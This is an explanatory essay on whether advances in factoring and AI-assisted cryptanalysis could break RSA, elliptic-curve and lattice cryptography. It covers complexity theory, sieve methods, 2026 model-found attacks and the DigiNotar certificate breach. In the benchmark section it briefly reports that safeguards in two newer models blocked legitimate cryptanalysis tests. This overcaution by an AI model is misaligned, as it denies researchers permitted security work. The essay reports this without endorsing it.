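P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists treat these problems as easy. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Factoring is in NP because a computer can check an answer by multiplying the factors. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but no one has proven it.

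Finding a private key is also an NP problem, because an attacker who guesses a key can quickly test it by encrypting a message with the public key and trying to decrypt it. If P and NP were the same, the attacker could also find the key quickly. A proof that a public-key system has no fast attack would therefore prove that P differs from NP, which is one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

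The P versus NP problem may not stay open. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) reports that on 24 November OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a related statement that researchers regard as a step towards proving P ≠ NP. According to ENTER.CO's *La "bomba" de la IA que podría romper el cifrado de internet*, Scott Aaronson then wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

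Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that RSA is secure. It would show only that every fast method for solving the hardest problems in NP fails on some inputs. A cryptographic system is secure only if every fast method of breaking it fails on nearly all the keys that people generate. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a system based on one of the hardest problems in NP, the knapsack problem, which asks which numbers in a list add up to a given total. Adi Shamir broke the system four years later because the keys it generated were unusually easy cases of the problem.

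Factoring might also be easy even if P ≠ NP. A fast method for any of the hardest problems in NP, called NP-complete, would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Theorists doubt that factoring is NP-complete, because yes-or-no questions about a number's factors have short proofs for either answer, while NP-complete problems don't seem to have short proofs of "no". For example, you can prove that a number has a prime factor below 1,000 by showing that factor, or prove that it has none by listing all its prime factors.

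### What a security proof proves

Most security proofs in cryptography are reductions, which show that anyone who could break the system could also solve another problem that people believe is hard.

Breaking the encryption system that Michael Rabin published in 1979 is as hard as factoring. The system encrypts a message by squaring it and keeping the remainder after dividing by n, the product of two secret primes. If you had a machine that could undo this for n = 55, you could use it to factor 55. You would choose a number, say 7, square it and give the machine 49. Four numbers below 55 have squares that leave a remainder of 49: 7, 18, 37 and 48. The machine receives only the 49, so its answer can't depend on which one you chose. If it returns 18, subtracting 7 gives 11, which is a factor of 55. If it returns 37, the difference is 30, which shares the factor 5 with 55. The other two answers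 don't help, but you can try again with a new number.

Nobody has proved that breaking RSA is as hard as factoring the key, and in some settings an attacker may not need to factor it. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* describes a 2026 paper on "textbook" RSA, which applies the private key to numbers without first adding padding. An attacker who could get a device to do this billions of times would need about 2⁹⁰ operations to break 2,048-bit RSA, compared with 2¹¹² to factor the key. Peer reviewers had not yet checked the result.

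Lattice cryptography has a stronger kind of reduction. In 2005 Oded Regev showed that a fast method for solving random cases of learning with errors would yield a fast quantum method for the hardest cases of certain other lattice problems. This addresses the worry that random keys might be easy to break even if the hardest cases are hard. But nobody has proved that those lattice problems are hard, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee at the key sizes ML-KEM uses.

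### From trial division to the number field sieve

The simplest way to factor a number is trial division, which means dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and so on until one leaves no remainder. For a 2,048-bit RSA key, this could take about 2¹⁰²⁴ steps.

Faster methods look for two different numbers, x and y, whose squares leave the same remainder on division by n. Then n divides x² − y², which equals (x − y) × (x + y). If n divides neither x − y nor x + y, then x − y shares a factor with n that a computer can extract almost instantly.

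To factor 1,649, start just above its square root:

- 41² = 1,681, which leaves 32 = 2⁵
- 42² = 1,764, which leaves 115 = 5 × 23
- 43² = 1,849, which leaves 200 = 2³ × 5²

None of these remainders is a square, but the product of two of them is, since 32 × 200 = 6,400 = 80². So (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder when divided by 1,649. 41 × 43 = 1,763, which leaves a remainder of 114, and 114 − 80 = 34. The numbers 34 and 1,649 share the factor 17, which gives 1,649 = 17 × 97.

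The quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance devised in 1981, does this on a large scale. It collects remainders that are smooth, meaning they have only small prime factors, and then finds a set of them whose product is a square. The number field sieve, which several mathematicians developed around 1990, has the same two stages. It replaces the quadratic sieve's simple formula with higher-degree polynomials and more exotic number systems, as *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search* (2026) outlines. The numbers it tests are smaller, so more of them are smooth.

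Lenstra and Pomerance (1992), in *A rigorous time bound for factoring integers*, use a notation that covers both methods:

L[a, b] = exp(b × (ln n)^a × (ln ln n)^(1 − a))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and exp(z) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The exponent a matters most. If a is 1, the work grows exponentially with the number of digits, and if a is 0, it grows only as a fixed power. The number field sieve has a = 1/3 and b = 1.923 (the cube root of 64/9), so it takes roughly

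exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3)) steps.

In words, multiply the cube root of the number's logarithm by the two-thirds power of the logarithm of that logarithm, then by 1.923, and raise e to the result. The formula leaves out smaller terms, so the last column of this table is approximate:

| Method | Date | Exponent a | Steps for a 2,048-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial division | Antiquity | 1 | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
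| Quadratic sieve | 1981 | 1/2 | 2¹⁴⁶ |
| Number field sieve | About 1990 | 1/3 | 2¹¹⁷ |

The running-time formulas for the two sieves are partly conjecture because they assume that smooth numbers turn up as often as they would among random numbers. The best fully proved running time had been Lenstra and Pomerance's L[1/2, 1]. On 25 November 2026 Google published a paper with a claimed proof of L[1/3, 105] by its AI system Cogentic, according to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026). Google had not yet released the files needed to check the proof by computer. Even if the proof is correct, the constant 105 is so large that the guaranteed bound for a 2,048-bit key is about 2⁶⁴⁰⁰ steps, far more than trial division needs. Aaronson called it an important theoretical result with no practical use against encryption.

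### How far the records are from 2,048 bits

In 2020 a French and American team factored RSA-250, an 829-bit challenge number. *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) puts the work at 2,700 years for a single processor core, which the team spread over tens of thousands of machines.

Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored the 862-bit number RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports that he ran the number field sieve on graphics processors (GPUs) and AI coding agents helped him speed up the software. The program found 8.3 billion distinct relations, which correspond to the three lines in the example above, and combined them using a table with 656 million rows. The computation took about 4,900 GPU-days, which Lu priced at $414,000. The same month, Steve Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit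 number RSA-896 with help from Claude and up to 2,048 GPUs, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026).

By the formula above, a 2,048-bit key would take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896 and 90 billion times as much as RSA-260. At Lu's prices, that would cost around $37 quadrillion, a few hundred times what the world economy produces in a year. This rough estimate ignores the enormous memory such a computation would need. Lu estimated that he had made the main stage about ten times cheaper to run than it is with the best public software. Engineers would need eleven more improvements of that size to factor a 2,048-bit key for what he spent.

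A lower exponent would reduce the work far more. If someone found a method with a = 1/4 and the same b, the formula implies that factoring a 2,048-bit key would take less than a thirtieth of the work that factoring RSA-260 took.

### The surprise of 2013

Mathematicians did find such an improvement for a related problem, computing discrete logarithms. The first six powers of 2, divided by 11, leave the remainders 2, 4, 8, 5, 10 and 9. Finding the discrete logarithm of 9 means working out that it comes from the sixth power. With much larger numbers this seems about as hard as factoring, and many public-key systems depend on it. Some of these systems use whole numbers modulo a prime, as here, and others use points on an elliptic curve. Cryptographers had also proposed systems based on small-characteristic fields, whose elements are polynomials with coefficients from a small set such as 0 and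 1.

From 1984 the best method for these polynomial fields had an exponent of 1/3, the same as the number field sieve has now. In February 2013 Antoine Joux lowered this to 1/4. By June he, Razvan Barbulescu, Pierrick Gaudry and Emmanuel Thomé had a quasi-polynomial method, in which the number of steps for an n-bit key grows roughly as n to the power log n. That is slower than under any formula in which a is above zero. In 2012 the largest such field broken had 923 bits. By May 2013 Joux had broken one with 6,168 bits, and cryptographers gave up on these fields.

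That August, Alex Stamos and three colleagues told the Black Hat security conference that RSA had a small but real chance of becoming unusable within five years. RSA remained usable, and nobody has extended the method to factoring. The method relies on a formula that splits completely into simple pieces in those fields, which lets the attacker find smooth relations with almost no computation. No equivalent is known for whole numbers. These methods have not worked against elliptic curves either. The best established attack on a well-chosen 256-bit curve still takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, although the unreviewed October 2026 preprint claims a faster attack on very large curves.

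So the 2013 result is only weak evidence about RSA. It is better evidence that little can be inferred from a long period without progress, since the exponent stayed the same for 29 years and then fell sharply in five months.

### Testing for primes proved easy

In 1801 Carl Friedrich Gauss described recognising primes and factoring other numbers as a single problem, one of the most important in arithmetic. The two tasks turned out to be very different. If n is an odd prime, dividing 2 to the power n − 1 by n leaves remainder 1. Dividing 2⁵⁴ by 55 leaves remainder 49, so 55 is not prime. This test is fast even for huge numbers, but it does not find the factors, which for 55 are 5 and 11.

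Some composite numbers pass this simple test, so in the 1970s researchers developed better ones that use random choices and are almost never wrong. RSA users rely on such tests to generate their keys. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena proved that primality testing is in P. Specialists had half expected the result but not such a short proof, most of it using fairly elementary algebra. Experts had missed a simple method for decades, and they might also have missed one for factoring. But nobody has managed to turn any of these tests into a way of finding factors.

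### Arguments about a fast factoring method

The main reason to think factoring is hard for conventional computers is that people have long tried and failed to find a fast method. Mathematicians have had a strong incentive since RSA appeared in 1977, but the exponent in the best known algorithm's running time has not improved since about 1990. Recent factoring records have come from better engineering.

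Decades of failure to find a fast factoring method seem to be some evidence that none is easy to find, since otherwise somebody would probably have found one by now. Some people deny that failure is evidence at all, such as the physicist Luboš Motl, who argued that in discrete mathematics partial evidence "just cannot exist". Aaronson disputes this in *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*. It is harder to know how much searching people did in those decades, since only a small number of specialists have ever worked seriously on the problem.

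The 36 years without a better exponent are less reassuring if AI greatly increases the amount of searching. Laplace's rule of succession gives a crude estimate of the chance of something that has never happened, based on how many times it could have. Here it gives about a 1 in 38 chance of a better exponent in the next year. If AI systems did ten years' worth of human searching in that year, the chance would be 21%. The rule ignores the possibility that people have already tried all the promising ideas, and a better exponent would not necessarily be a practical break.

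Theory also offers little reassurance. No published proof rules out a factoring method nearly as fast as multiplication. A fast factoring method would contradict no major conjecture except those cryptographers made about factoring itself, whereas a fast method for an NP-complete problem would upend much of computer science. Computers can already factor polynomials quickly, which shows that factoring is not hard in every setting.

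Peter Shor's 1994 quantum algorithm shows that whole numbers also have structure that a machine could exploit. When the powers of 2 are divided by 55, the remainders repeat every twenty steps, so 2²⁰ leaves 1. Halfway through the cycle, 2¹⁰ leaves 34. This means that 34² − 1, which equals 33 × 35, is a multiple of 55, and 33 shares the factor 11 with 55. The cycle for a real RSA key is far too long to step through, but a quantum computer could work on all the powers at once and combine the results so that measuring them reveals the cycle's length.

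The programmer George Hotz argued in *Polynomial Time Factoring Algorithm* (2026) that AI only needs to find slightly more of this structure. He also believes that ordinary computers can do quickly anything that quantum computers can. Few theorists would go that far. Work following a 1994 result by Daniel Simon proved that an ordinary computer can't find the length of a long cycle quickly just by looking up values. A fast method for ordinary computers would have to use some other property of whole numbers, and nobody has found one that is enough.

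Even Shor, who invented the best-known quantum algorithm for factoring, misjudged how it could be improved. In 2023 Regev found a variant that needs fewer operations for large numbers. In Quanta Magazine's *Thirty Years Later, a Speed Boost for Quantum Factoring* (2023), Shor said he would have expected any algorithm with this basic outline to fail, "but I was wrong".

Experts in late 2026 mostly doubted that anyone had a fast classical method. On 24 November Aaronson wrote that he had heard many rumours that AI companies had one. He later added that these were only rumours, and that the discoveries he was nearly certain about fell far short of such a method. On 30 November the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called claims that someone had cracked RSA "just plain irresponsible". Both were judging whether a method had already been found, so their views are little evidence of whether one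 exists.

### What should change the estimate

A new factoring record should change the estimate only if it takes much less computation than the number field sieve would. Thomé, who worked on RSA-250, told Scientific American for *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that he expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much computation, so factoring it was no sign of new mathematics. By the formula, a 1,024-bit key would take about eighty times the work of RSA-260, or some $30 million at Lu's prices, so a rich organisation could factor one without any new idea. The factors of a 2,048-bit challenge number would suggest new mathematics, and anyone could check them in a moment.

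A proof that factoring is in P would be a much stronger warning than a new factoring record, even if the method were too slow to use on real keys. Aaronson told *Nature* that such a result would still disprove the idea that factoring needs exponential time, and researchers have often made a first polynomial method much faster. A verified method with an exponent below 1/3 would also be serious, and cryptographers would need to work out how much computation it would take at real key sizes before deciding how quickly to act.

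The NSA's warning of 2 December should make us think it more likely that some deployed system is weaker than people thought, because the agency and several companies had seen the evidence. We can learn less from it about factoring, because the agency did not name the systems.

If an AI company spent millions of dollars looking for a better factoring method and found none, that would be a reason to trust RSA more, especially if the same system had solved comparable problems. Chris Peikert asked companies in November to report such failures. Without those reports, outsiders can't tell whether the companies have searched hard for a factoring method or have barely started.

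## What AI systems had found in cryptography by December 2026

From July through November 2026, AI companies published attacks on a proposed signature scheme, on weakened versions of several ciphers and on lattice problems related to the new post-quantum standards. They also claimed to have disproved a conjecture that computer scientists had relied on for more than two decades. None of this published work breaks a system in use.

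### HAWK

HAWK disguises a very regular lattice with a secret transformation. The public key describes the disguised lattice, and a forger has to work out how it lines up with the original. Symmetries of the lattice, called automorphisms, can help. For example, the grid on squared paper looks the same after a quarter turn around a point where two lines cross. Anthropic's model, Claude Mythos Preview, found an automorphism of HAWK's lattice that no earlier attack had used. Using it greatly shortens the search for the private key.

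Several copies of the model worked on the problem together, with access to mathematical software and published papers. According to Anthropic, one copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work, and they exchanged messages until both accepted the attack. The researcher in charge mostly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas. The 60 hours included the checking.

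The attack cuts the work of breaking HAWK-256, a small version that the designers offered as a challenge, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that the model used two HAWK-256 public keys to recover keys that could forge signatures, in a few hours on one server. Anthropic told the designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK from NIST's competition the next day, according to ITWeb.

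People were already close to the same attack. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, Daan van Gent, who had been working towards it with Ludo Pulles, says only one modest step was missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and a person reached similar results later that week. A separate team attacked HAWK by a different route using GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model. Someone would therefore probably have broken HAWK soon without Mythos. The episode is better evidence that a model can finish a line of attack quickly than that it can start one.

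### AES, LEA and other ciphers

The AES result improves a meet-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker stores a large table of partial calculations and searches it for matches. At one stage, the earlier attack had to try 256 values and look each one up. The model devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to try each one. The new fingerprint takes longer to compute, but the model found other savings. Overall, the attack on seven rounds of AES became 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one measures running time.

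An Anthropic researcher chose the target and built the software that let the model propose ideas and test them. The later prompts contained no cryptography. They were instructions to stay with the same cipher and look for something worth publishing. The model found the main idea after three days and had produced about a billion tokens, or fragments of words, by the time it finished refining the attack. Anthropic's staff, who were not experts in cryptography, then spent several hundred hours learning enough to check the result and write the paper. Anthropic says each of its two main attacks cost $100,000, but that figure covers only the fees for the model.

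The speed-up is small compared with the protection that each round adds. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) reports that the best earlier attacks took about 2¹⁶ steps on five rounds of AES, 2⁴⁰ on six and 2¹⁰⁰ on seven. The seventh round therefore multiplies the attacker's work by about 2⁶⁰, while the model's improvement divides it by less than 2¹⁰. Full AES-128 has three more rounds, and the seven-round attack still needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen inputs.

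Mythos Preview made a larger but less publicised improvement in attacking the Lightweight Encryption Algorithm (LEA), an international standard for small devices. LEA has 24 rounds in its smallest version. The best earlier attack on 13 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of inputs, far more than anyone could collect. Mythos Preview found one that needs fewer than 2³⁰ inputs, about a billion, and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. It also recovered keys from another cipher, Serpent, reduced to six of its 32 rounds. Anthropic could test both attacks on random keys, so it is more confident in them than in the AES result. But when it announced them in July, it had not yet worked out their exact limits, and the LEA attack did not reach the other 11 rounds.

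### CryptanalysisBench

Individual successes are little evidence of how often a model fails, so Fluri and colleagues assembled 191 cryptographic schemes to measure this. Most of the schemes were entries in four NIST competitions. Three of the paper's eight authors work at Anthropic. The model receives a scheme's source code and must write a program that breaks the scheme. A separate computer holds the secret key so that the model can't read it, then runs the finished program against fresh keys. If a program could succeed by guessing between two answers, it has to be right at least 17 times out of 20, which random guessing would achieve in about one set of 20 in a thousand.

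People had published practical attacks on 49 of the schemes. The other 142 had no known practical attack, except for four whose known attacks were too slow for the first group. The team tested these 142 at full strength and in weakened versions, such as ones with fewer rounds or shorter keys. The table shows the percentage that each model broke in at least one of two runs.

| Schemes | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
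|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known practical attack | 85.7 | 75.5 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 65.3 |
| Weakened, easy | 35.7 | 19.3 | 17.1 | 22.1 | 14.3 |
| Weakened, medium | 23.6 | 11.4 | 8.6 | 13.6 | 9.3 |
| Weakened, hard | 16.9 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| Full strength | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.7 | 5.9 | 4.4 |

The models together broke 14 schemes at full strength. Ten of these breaks came from programming mistakes in the designers' own code, two from gaps in the written specification, and only two from flaws in the design itself.

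One of these was in SpoC, a method for encrypting and authenticating messages on small devices. SpoC normally scrambles its internal state before it starts. One version skips this step if the message and its accompanying data are both empty. An attacker who asks for one empty message and one short message can work out the internal state, run the scrambling backwards and recover the key. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 found this independently. The other design flaw was in KINDI, an encryption scheme whose designers had published a proof that it needed no extra check during decryption. The proof assumed that only one encrypted message could lead to a given key. Mythos 5 found that slightly altered messages could lead to the same key, and used this to recover the secret. Fluri and colleagues believe both flaws were new.

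High scores on the 49 schemes with published attacks are harder to interpret, because a model may remember the attack from its training. The team therefore included AIMer, a Korean signature scheme whose attack appeared in May 2026, after the models' reported training cutoffs. The attack uses data that AIMer produces from one secret key and many different public values, and the simpler of the two published methods needs about 109 of these values. Two Claude models found their own method, which worked with 25, but no model found the stronger published method, which was the paper's main contribution.

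No model broke SIKE, even though Castryck and Decru's attack had been public for four years. The models usually identified the right attack on the schemes they failed to break, but ran out of time before they had a working program. The results may be out of date, because safeguards in two newer models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, blocked the tests.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof about the difficulty of 3-SAT, a much more general problem. You have a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables, with at most three variables in each condition, and must decide whether some setting of the variables satisfies them all. For example, setting A to yes and B and C to no satisfies the conditions "A or B or C is yes", "A or B is no" and "C is no". With n variables there are 2ⁿ settings to try.

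The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that every method needs a number of steps exponential in n in the worst case. A method that took 2^(n/1000) steps would be a huge improvement but consistent with ETH, because the exponent would still grow in proportion to n. A method that took 2^√n steps on every input would refute it. Hundreds of papers assume ETH to show that other problems have no fast solution.

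OpenAI's algorithm counts all the settings that satisfy a formula. The exponent in its running time is n multiplied by a factor that shrinks towards zero as n grows, which is enough to refute ETH. The algorithm does not run in polynomial time, so it does not show that P equals NP. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the model found the proof on 16 October and checked it the next day with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal argument. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper, but one that would still refute ETH. Lean also cannot check whether the formal statement means what its authors intended, so a person has to do that.

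The day after the announcement, Szeider published *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. He found that the formal statement was correct but did not judge the proof. He also calculated that the version of the algorithm that achieves the main result tries every setting, and so saves no work, unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80, so the algorithm is exhaustive search on any formula that could fit in a computer.

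Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who formulated ETH, are organising an outside review with Ryan Williams of MIT. All three said their involvement was not a certification. Anthropic has also published a proof that ETH is false. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reported at the end of October that nobody had independently verified either company's proof. A month later, the CIRG cryptographers referred to "OpenAI's refutation" without qualification and said others had already used it to design slightly faster theoretical attacks on structured lattices. This suggests that specialists take the proof seriously, but it does not replace the review's verdict.

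RSA does not depend on ETH, since methods for factoring in less than exponential time have existed for decades. A correct refutation would matter more as a warning about how much to trust a long-standing conjecture. However, not all experts had accepted ETH. Williams had long doubted it, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*.

### The attack on structured lattices

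The November result comes closest to systems in use. It concerns a special form of learning with errors, the problem of recovering secret numbers from equations with small random errors. In the unstructured form, the coefficients in every equation are random. ML-KEM and ML-DSA arrange them in square blocks, where each row is the row above with its last number moved to the front and its sign changed. If one row of a small block is 5, 2, 7, 1, the next is −1, 5, 2, 7. One row then describes a whole block, which shortens keys and speeds up computation. Even with this saving, two computers exchange 2,272 bytes to agree on a key with ML-KEM-768, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve method (Patton and Schwabe, 2025, *Prepping for post-quantum*).

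Cryptographers have always known that an attacker might be able to exploit this pattern. But Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks don't use it and treat structured lattices as if they were as hard as unstructured ones. Anthropic's attack uses the pattern and needs a quantum computer.

Its running time depends on two numbers. The size of each block is n, and the rank k is roughly the number of blocks along each side of the table of coefficients. For a fixed k, the number of steps grows as n to a power proportional to log n. Like the 2013 method for discrete logarithms, this is quasi-polynomial, and it eventually beats any exponential attack. Suppose, with invented constants, that an older attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and the new one takes 2^(16 × (log₂ n)²):

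| Block size n | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2¹⁶⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²³⁰⁴ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²⁷⁰⁴ |

With these constants, the new attack becomes the faster of the two at a block size of just under 5,000, where both are far from feasible. At 256, the size in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, it is far slower. CIRG's estimate for the real attack is similar. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of either standard.

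The attack is no more effective against larger versions of the standards either, because their designers kept n at 256 and raised the rank k. The rank is 2 in ML-KEM-512, 3 in ML-KEM-768 and 4 in ML-KEM-1024. Keeping n fixed lets programmers use one fast routine for multiplying blocks at every security level, and a block of 256 entries can hold a 256-bit secret at one bit per entry. Increasing k makes the new attack much slower, since k is also in the exponent of its running time. FN-DSA, another lattice signature scheme that NIST is standardising, uses blocks of 512 or 1,024, which are still far too small for the attack to be useful.

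Anthropic also published formal Lean versions of the main claims, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*. The formal versions matter because no one can run the attack, and claims of this kind are often wrong. In May 2026 another paper claimed to break ML-KEM. *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU* reports that the former NIST cryptographer Daniel Apon found that the quantity attacked in that paper did not depend on the secret key.

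The other three November papers were better news for cryptographers. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, they show how a solution to one lattice problem can help solve another, and they refine estimates of how well existing attacks work. Anthropic said the papers had increased its confidence in unstructured lattices, and CIRG agreed that they strengthened the theory behind those lattices. Anthropic also found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured systems. Unstructured systems are less efficient, but a user who can accept that has more reason to choose one now.

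In The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic called the main result "a limited signal" that someone might later find weaknesses in structured lattices, but still regarded ML-KEM and ML-DSA as two of the strongest public-key algorithms available. The title quotes Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency infrastructure firm and thought the papers had scared people for no reason. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, was more worried and said researchers needed other foundations, at least as a backup, for systems that compute on encrypted data.

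### A trend or a stress test

Some people see these results as steps towards a practical break. Anthropic says that within a year language models went from failing against the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. The work is also cheap by research standards, and a company could easily afford to spend a hundred times as much attacking RSA or elliptic curves. A non-specialist can direct it. The LEA result shows that an attack can go abruptly from impossible to easy, though in that case the cipher was a weakened one.

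Others see these breaks as ordinary stress-testing. HAWK was in a competition meant to find such flaws before anyone relied on the winner. SpoC and KINDI had also been competition entries, and neither won. The systems that billions of people use have so far survived every published attack by a model. Ducas's view of HAWK supports this reading. He argues that the last step is often easier than finding the right direction, because by then you know where you want to go. A model that mainly finishes what people have started is most dangerous to schemes with a nearly complete attack in the literature. The published work on factoring and elliptic curves does not appear to include such an attack.

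The published results support the first group's view of the models' ability and the second group's view of the damage. The models have clearly improved, but progress against young or neglected schemes is weak evidence about RSA, which far more people have tried to break. The lattice attack is stronger evidence because it introduced a new method against a problem that specialists had studied closely. It requires so much computation that a practical attack is still a long way off, though CIRG expects others to improve it soon.

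Published results are also subject to a selection effect, because a responsible company would not immediately publish a practical break of a widely used system. The published results would look harmless whether or not anyone had found such a break, so it is less reassuring that none of them affects deployed systems. The discoveries behind the NSA's warning of 2 December are consistent with this effect, since companies disclosed them only in private.

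### What a failed attack is worth

Like Chris Peikert, CIRG asked AI companies to report their failed attacks and how much effort they had spent on each system. The value of such a report depends mainly on how likely the search was to find a flaw if one existed. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a scheme has a flaw within a model's reach. A failed search that would have found the flaw half the time lowers that chance to about 5%, while one that would have found it one time in twenty lowers it only to about 9.5%.

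The effort researchers put in affects what a model finds, because models stop searching too soon. If Anthropic had stopped when its model first found no attack on AES, it would have reported that the attempt failed.

Companies could estimate how likely a search was to find a flaw by running the same search on schemes with known flaws. Mythos 5 broke 42 of the 49 schemes in CryptanalysisBench, though it may have remembered some of the attacks. It also failed to break SIKE. If ML-KEM had a flaw that was equally hard to exploit, a search of the same length would probably have missed it too, and the company would have reported that ML-KEM had resisted attack.

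CIRG counts Anthropic's failed attacks on unstructured-lattice systems as meaningful evidence that those systems are secure. But if companies reported such results regularly, one that found a practical break could not honestly report a failure and might not want to announce a success. If it had published results for every other major system, rivals would know from the missing report where to look.

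## What would fail if public-key cryptography broke

A fast attack on RSA and elliptic curves would expose much of what AES protects on the internet, even though AES itself and the common hash functions would remain intact. Computers use public-key cryptography to agree on the AES key and to check whom they are sharing it with.

### One web connection

When a customer opens her bank's website, her browser and the bank's server go through three steps:

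1. Certificate. The server sends a certificate, a short file stating that a particular public key belongs to the bank's web address. A company called a certificate authority has signed it. The browser checks the signature with the authority's public key, which came with the browser or the operating system.
2. Key agreement. The two computers agree on a secret number. The server signs the exchange with the private key that matches its certificate, which shows that nobody in between has substituted messages of his own.
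3. Session key. Both computers turn the secret number into an AES key for this connection and delete it afterwards.

Someone who can break the key agreement needs only a recording of the connection to read everything the customer and the bank sent, even though both computers deleted the session key. The recording contains the messages the computers exchanged in the open to agree on that key. From those messages, the attacker can compute the secret number, then the session key, and use it to decrypt the rest.

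Someone who can forge signatures can make a certificate for a bank's website. To use it, he also has to intercept a customer's connection to the bank. According to Microsoft's *Protecting yourself from attacks that leverage fraudulent DigiNotar digital certificates* (2011), he can do this from the customer's local network, from network equipment along the route, or by controlling the DNS server the customer's computer uses. He can forge the signature of any authority the browser trusts, not only the one the bank chose. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cyber-security agency, ENISA, put the number of authorities that browsers trusted in 2011 at about 600, any of which could vouch for any website.

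### Old secrets and new forgeries

Eavesdroppers could also decrypt the messages they had already recorded. Governments worry that adversaries are collecting encrypted data for this purpose, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later", though public evidence of it is thin. In June 2026, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), summarising a presidential order on cryptography, wrote only that foreign actors "may" be doing this. In December, the NSA was sure that adversaries were. The practice is feasible, since the US Army stored encrypted Soviet telegrams and decrypted some of them later.

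A stolen recording of encrypted traffic remains a risk for as long as its contents are sensitive. A card number expires in a few years, but exposing a diagnosis or an informant's name can harm that person at any point in their life.

Authenticity would be lost from the day someone could use the break. An attacker could then impersonate a bank in new conversations, though not in ones that had already ended. Some old documents would also come into doubt. If a contract carried only a digital signature from 2020, a court could not tell it from a later, backdated forgery unless an independent record showed that it existed before the break.

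The June order requires the most important US federal systems to adopt post-quantum key establishment by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track*. Putting key establishment first makes sense against quantum computers, because attackers can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later, but can't forge signatures until someone builds a large enough quantum computer. It makes less sense against an attack that an AI system might find tomorrow and that runs on existing computers, because signatures would then fail without warning.

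### DigiNotar, 2011

The break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, shows on a small scale what forged certificates can do. *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report by Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, says an intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011. He reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July and made his first false certificate on 10 July.

One false certificate covered every web address ending in google.com. Attackers used it for weeks to intercept traffic between Google and its users in Iran. They probably redirected those users by feeding forged answers to DNS servers, the type of attack Kaminsky had warned about in 2008. Fox-IT counted 298,140 IP addresses from which browsers had checked the certificate's validity with DigiNotar, 95% of them in Iran. The number of people affected is uncertain, because several can share an IP address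 and some browsers didn't check.

DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July, cancelled the false certificates it knew of and kept quiet. The public found out on 28 August, when someone posted the false Google certificate online. Investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not be sure they had found them all, because the intruder had tampered with the logs. He could also have made false certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. Nobody could therefore rely on any certificate from those servers, and browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether.

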